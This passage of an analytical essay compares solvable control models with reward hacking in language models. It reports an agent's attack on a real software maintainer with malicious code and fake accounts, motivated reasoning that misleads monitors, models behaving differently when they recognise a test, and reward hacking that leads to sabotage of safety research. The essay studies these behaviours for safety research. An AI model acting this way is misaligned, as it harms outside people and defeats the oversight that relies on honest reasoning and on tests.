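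The linearly solvable model, in which the controller pays for changing the system's natural probabilities, can represent this. Suppose the earlier example, with its one-in-a-million exploit, also has an easier one that would occur once in 10,000 attempts without control. Both earn the same extra reward R. By direct calculation:

| Extra reward R | Chance of cheating | After closing the easier exploit |
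|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 2% |
| 14 | 99% | 55% |
| 20 | 99.998% | 99.8% |

In the model, closing the easier loophole works well under moderate pressure but hardly at all under strong pressure. This fits the escalation Rogero describes, but the model could not have predicted that a later exploit would be an attack on another company.

Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench also found that they generally do, except for Claude models, while SpecBench, another benchmark, found the opposite. The regulator does little to settle the question, because a stronger optimizer only brings its gain closer to the best one for the proxy.

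A simpler comparison can account for both patterns. If an honest attempt passes the tests with probability h and cheating passes them with probability c, a model that maximizes its chance of passing cheats when c is greater than h. Suppose greater capability raises c from 0.6 to 0.8. The model stops cheating on a task where h also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but continues on a harder task where h rises only from 0.05 to 0.2. Rogero cites a related finding that models which do not cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions. But this explanation was made after the fact, and nobody measured h and c in advance.

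Some cases classed as reward hacking fit better in another category. Rogero includes a 2018 study in which networks learned to diagnose pneumonia partly by recognizing scans from hospitals with more cases, then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the diagnoses in the training data were correct, this failure is closer to that of the controller that relied on a second sensor. The flipped-feature formula at least predicts that an unreliable input can dominate even when a reliable one is available.

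Other findings have no counterpart in the solvable models. In METR's 2025 tests, the rate of reward hacking was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer intended. A linear-quadratic regulator takes no instructions, so it can't be used to predict their effect. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this effect, for reasons that Rogero describes as poorly understood. In a linear controller, training on one task affects another only through weights that both tasks use, and the theory gives no reason to expect cheating on tests and sabotaging research to share weights.

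### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing what AI agents could do in cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

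During the test, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test into the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

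After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every sample. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question's wording. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in just three of them.

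An LQG controller can reproduce part of this pattern. Suppose its filter estimates two variables, but the second does not appear in the cost or affect the first. The gain on the second variable is then zero, so the controller updates its estimate of that variable but never acts on it. If the variable stood for whether the target is a real person, the controller would attack even when its estimate indicated that the target was real. This is only an analogy, and the explicit instruction did change what Mythos 5 usually did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of the training.

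LQG cannot reproduce Mythos 5's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and none for the opposite conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file.

A Kalman filter's errors are equally likely to go in either direction. By the separation principle, the filter also does not depend on the cost, so the controller's objective cannot affect its state estimates. The principle therefore rules out the behaviour in language models that Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". They warn that this behaviour makes monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the false justification.

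### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A regulator with the wrong cost function makes the same mistake every time it is in the same state, whereas language models often give different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into *bias*, which stays the same across repeated attempts, and *variance*, which changes. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

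Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini reasoned for longer or took more actions. As a toy version, they trained small networks to predict each step of an optimizer descending a quadratic loss. As in the large models, the share of variance rose with the number of steps.

The toy problem and the language models agreed less well on the effect of size. In the toy problem, variance came to dominate as the networks grew. In the Qwen3 family of language models, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, and the trend was noisy.

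Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, LQR describes only part of what will go wrong. But long tasks can also produce consistent failures. For example, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample despite 16 pieces of contrary evidence.

### Assumptions that hide the problem

A frequent objection to toy models is that they leave out the dependence that makes proxies fail. Many models of Goodhart's law treat the proxy as the goal plus independent noise. In practice, the errors don't resemble independent noise, because people choose a proxy that works in ordinary conditions and it fails when conditions change. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. An expert's opinion of a proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal is effective at manipulating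 experts.

The usual reply is that a mathematical model at least states its assumptions, so that a critic can change one and calculate the result. Suppose the proxy normally equals the goal, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One option in a million is an artificial face, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 0. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99995. Direct calculation gives the average true value of the options with the highest proxy scores:

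| Options selected | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 2.7 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 |
| Top 1 in 500,000 | 2.5 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |

The revised model is as easy to solve as the original and shows the collapse that independent Gaussian noise would have hidden. So the objection is a reason to reject that noise assumption, but not to stop using solvable models.

But stating an assumption does not make it easy to check. In this example, a random sample of 100,000 options would contain no artificial face about 90% of the time. The proxy would then look perfect, and the person building the model would have no reason to add the exception. The reply is therefore more convincing when a model is used to refute a safety argument than when it is used to support one, because one plausible exception is enough to refute an argument, while supporting it requires confidence that no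 important exception is missing.

### What a fair test would look like

Most comparisons so far were made after the results were known, when it is easy to find a solvable model that fits. A fair test would fix a formula and its inputs in advance and measure the outcome on a large model. A few results come close to this. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling correctly predicted scores well beyond the range they had used to choose it. Malenfant's calculation of when a self-interested agent should pay for a safety check was accurate for some language models and badly wrong for Fable 5.

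The controller with two sensors suggests another test. The second sensor supplied m²/(1 + m²) of the final gain, where m is its scale. For a cue in a language model, m is unknown, but learning speed can be used instead. If the controller learned from each sensor alone, its gain would initially grow m² times as fast with the second sensor as with the first. A cue's predicted share is therefore its learning speed divided by the sum of both cues' speeds.

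Researchers could train separate copies of a language model on each of two cues and measure how quickly each cue begins to affect the log odds of the model's answers. If the model learned one cue four times as fast as the other, the formula would predict that the faster cue supplies 80% of the combined effect after training on examples where the two always agree. The researchers would publish this prediction, train the model on both cues, and then test it on examples where they conflict. A share near 50% or 100% would count against the formula.

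The overoptimization curve allows a test with more practical value. If the true gain follows d(α − βd), researchers could estimate α and β under weak optimization and predict where the gain will peak. Suppose their estimate of β is 20% too low. They would then place the peak at a KL divergence 56% too high, but stopping there would still achieve 94% of the greatest possible gain. A test should therefore measure both the accuracy of the predicted peak and the gain from stopping there, and compare both with a simple alternative, such as stopping where an earlier model peaked.

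Mania and colleagues recommend tuning a method on some problems and evaluating it on others, with many random seeds. The same precautions would keep researchers from choosing a formula that fit only by chance. Unlike linear-quadratic regulators, large models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation. A formula that predicted its behaviour in the simulation might fail once the model was in use.
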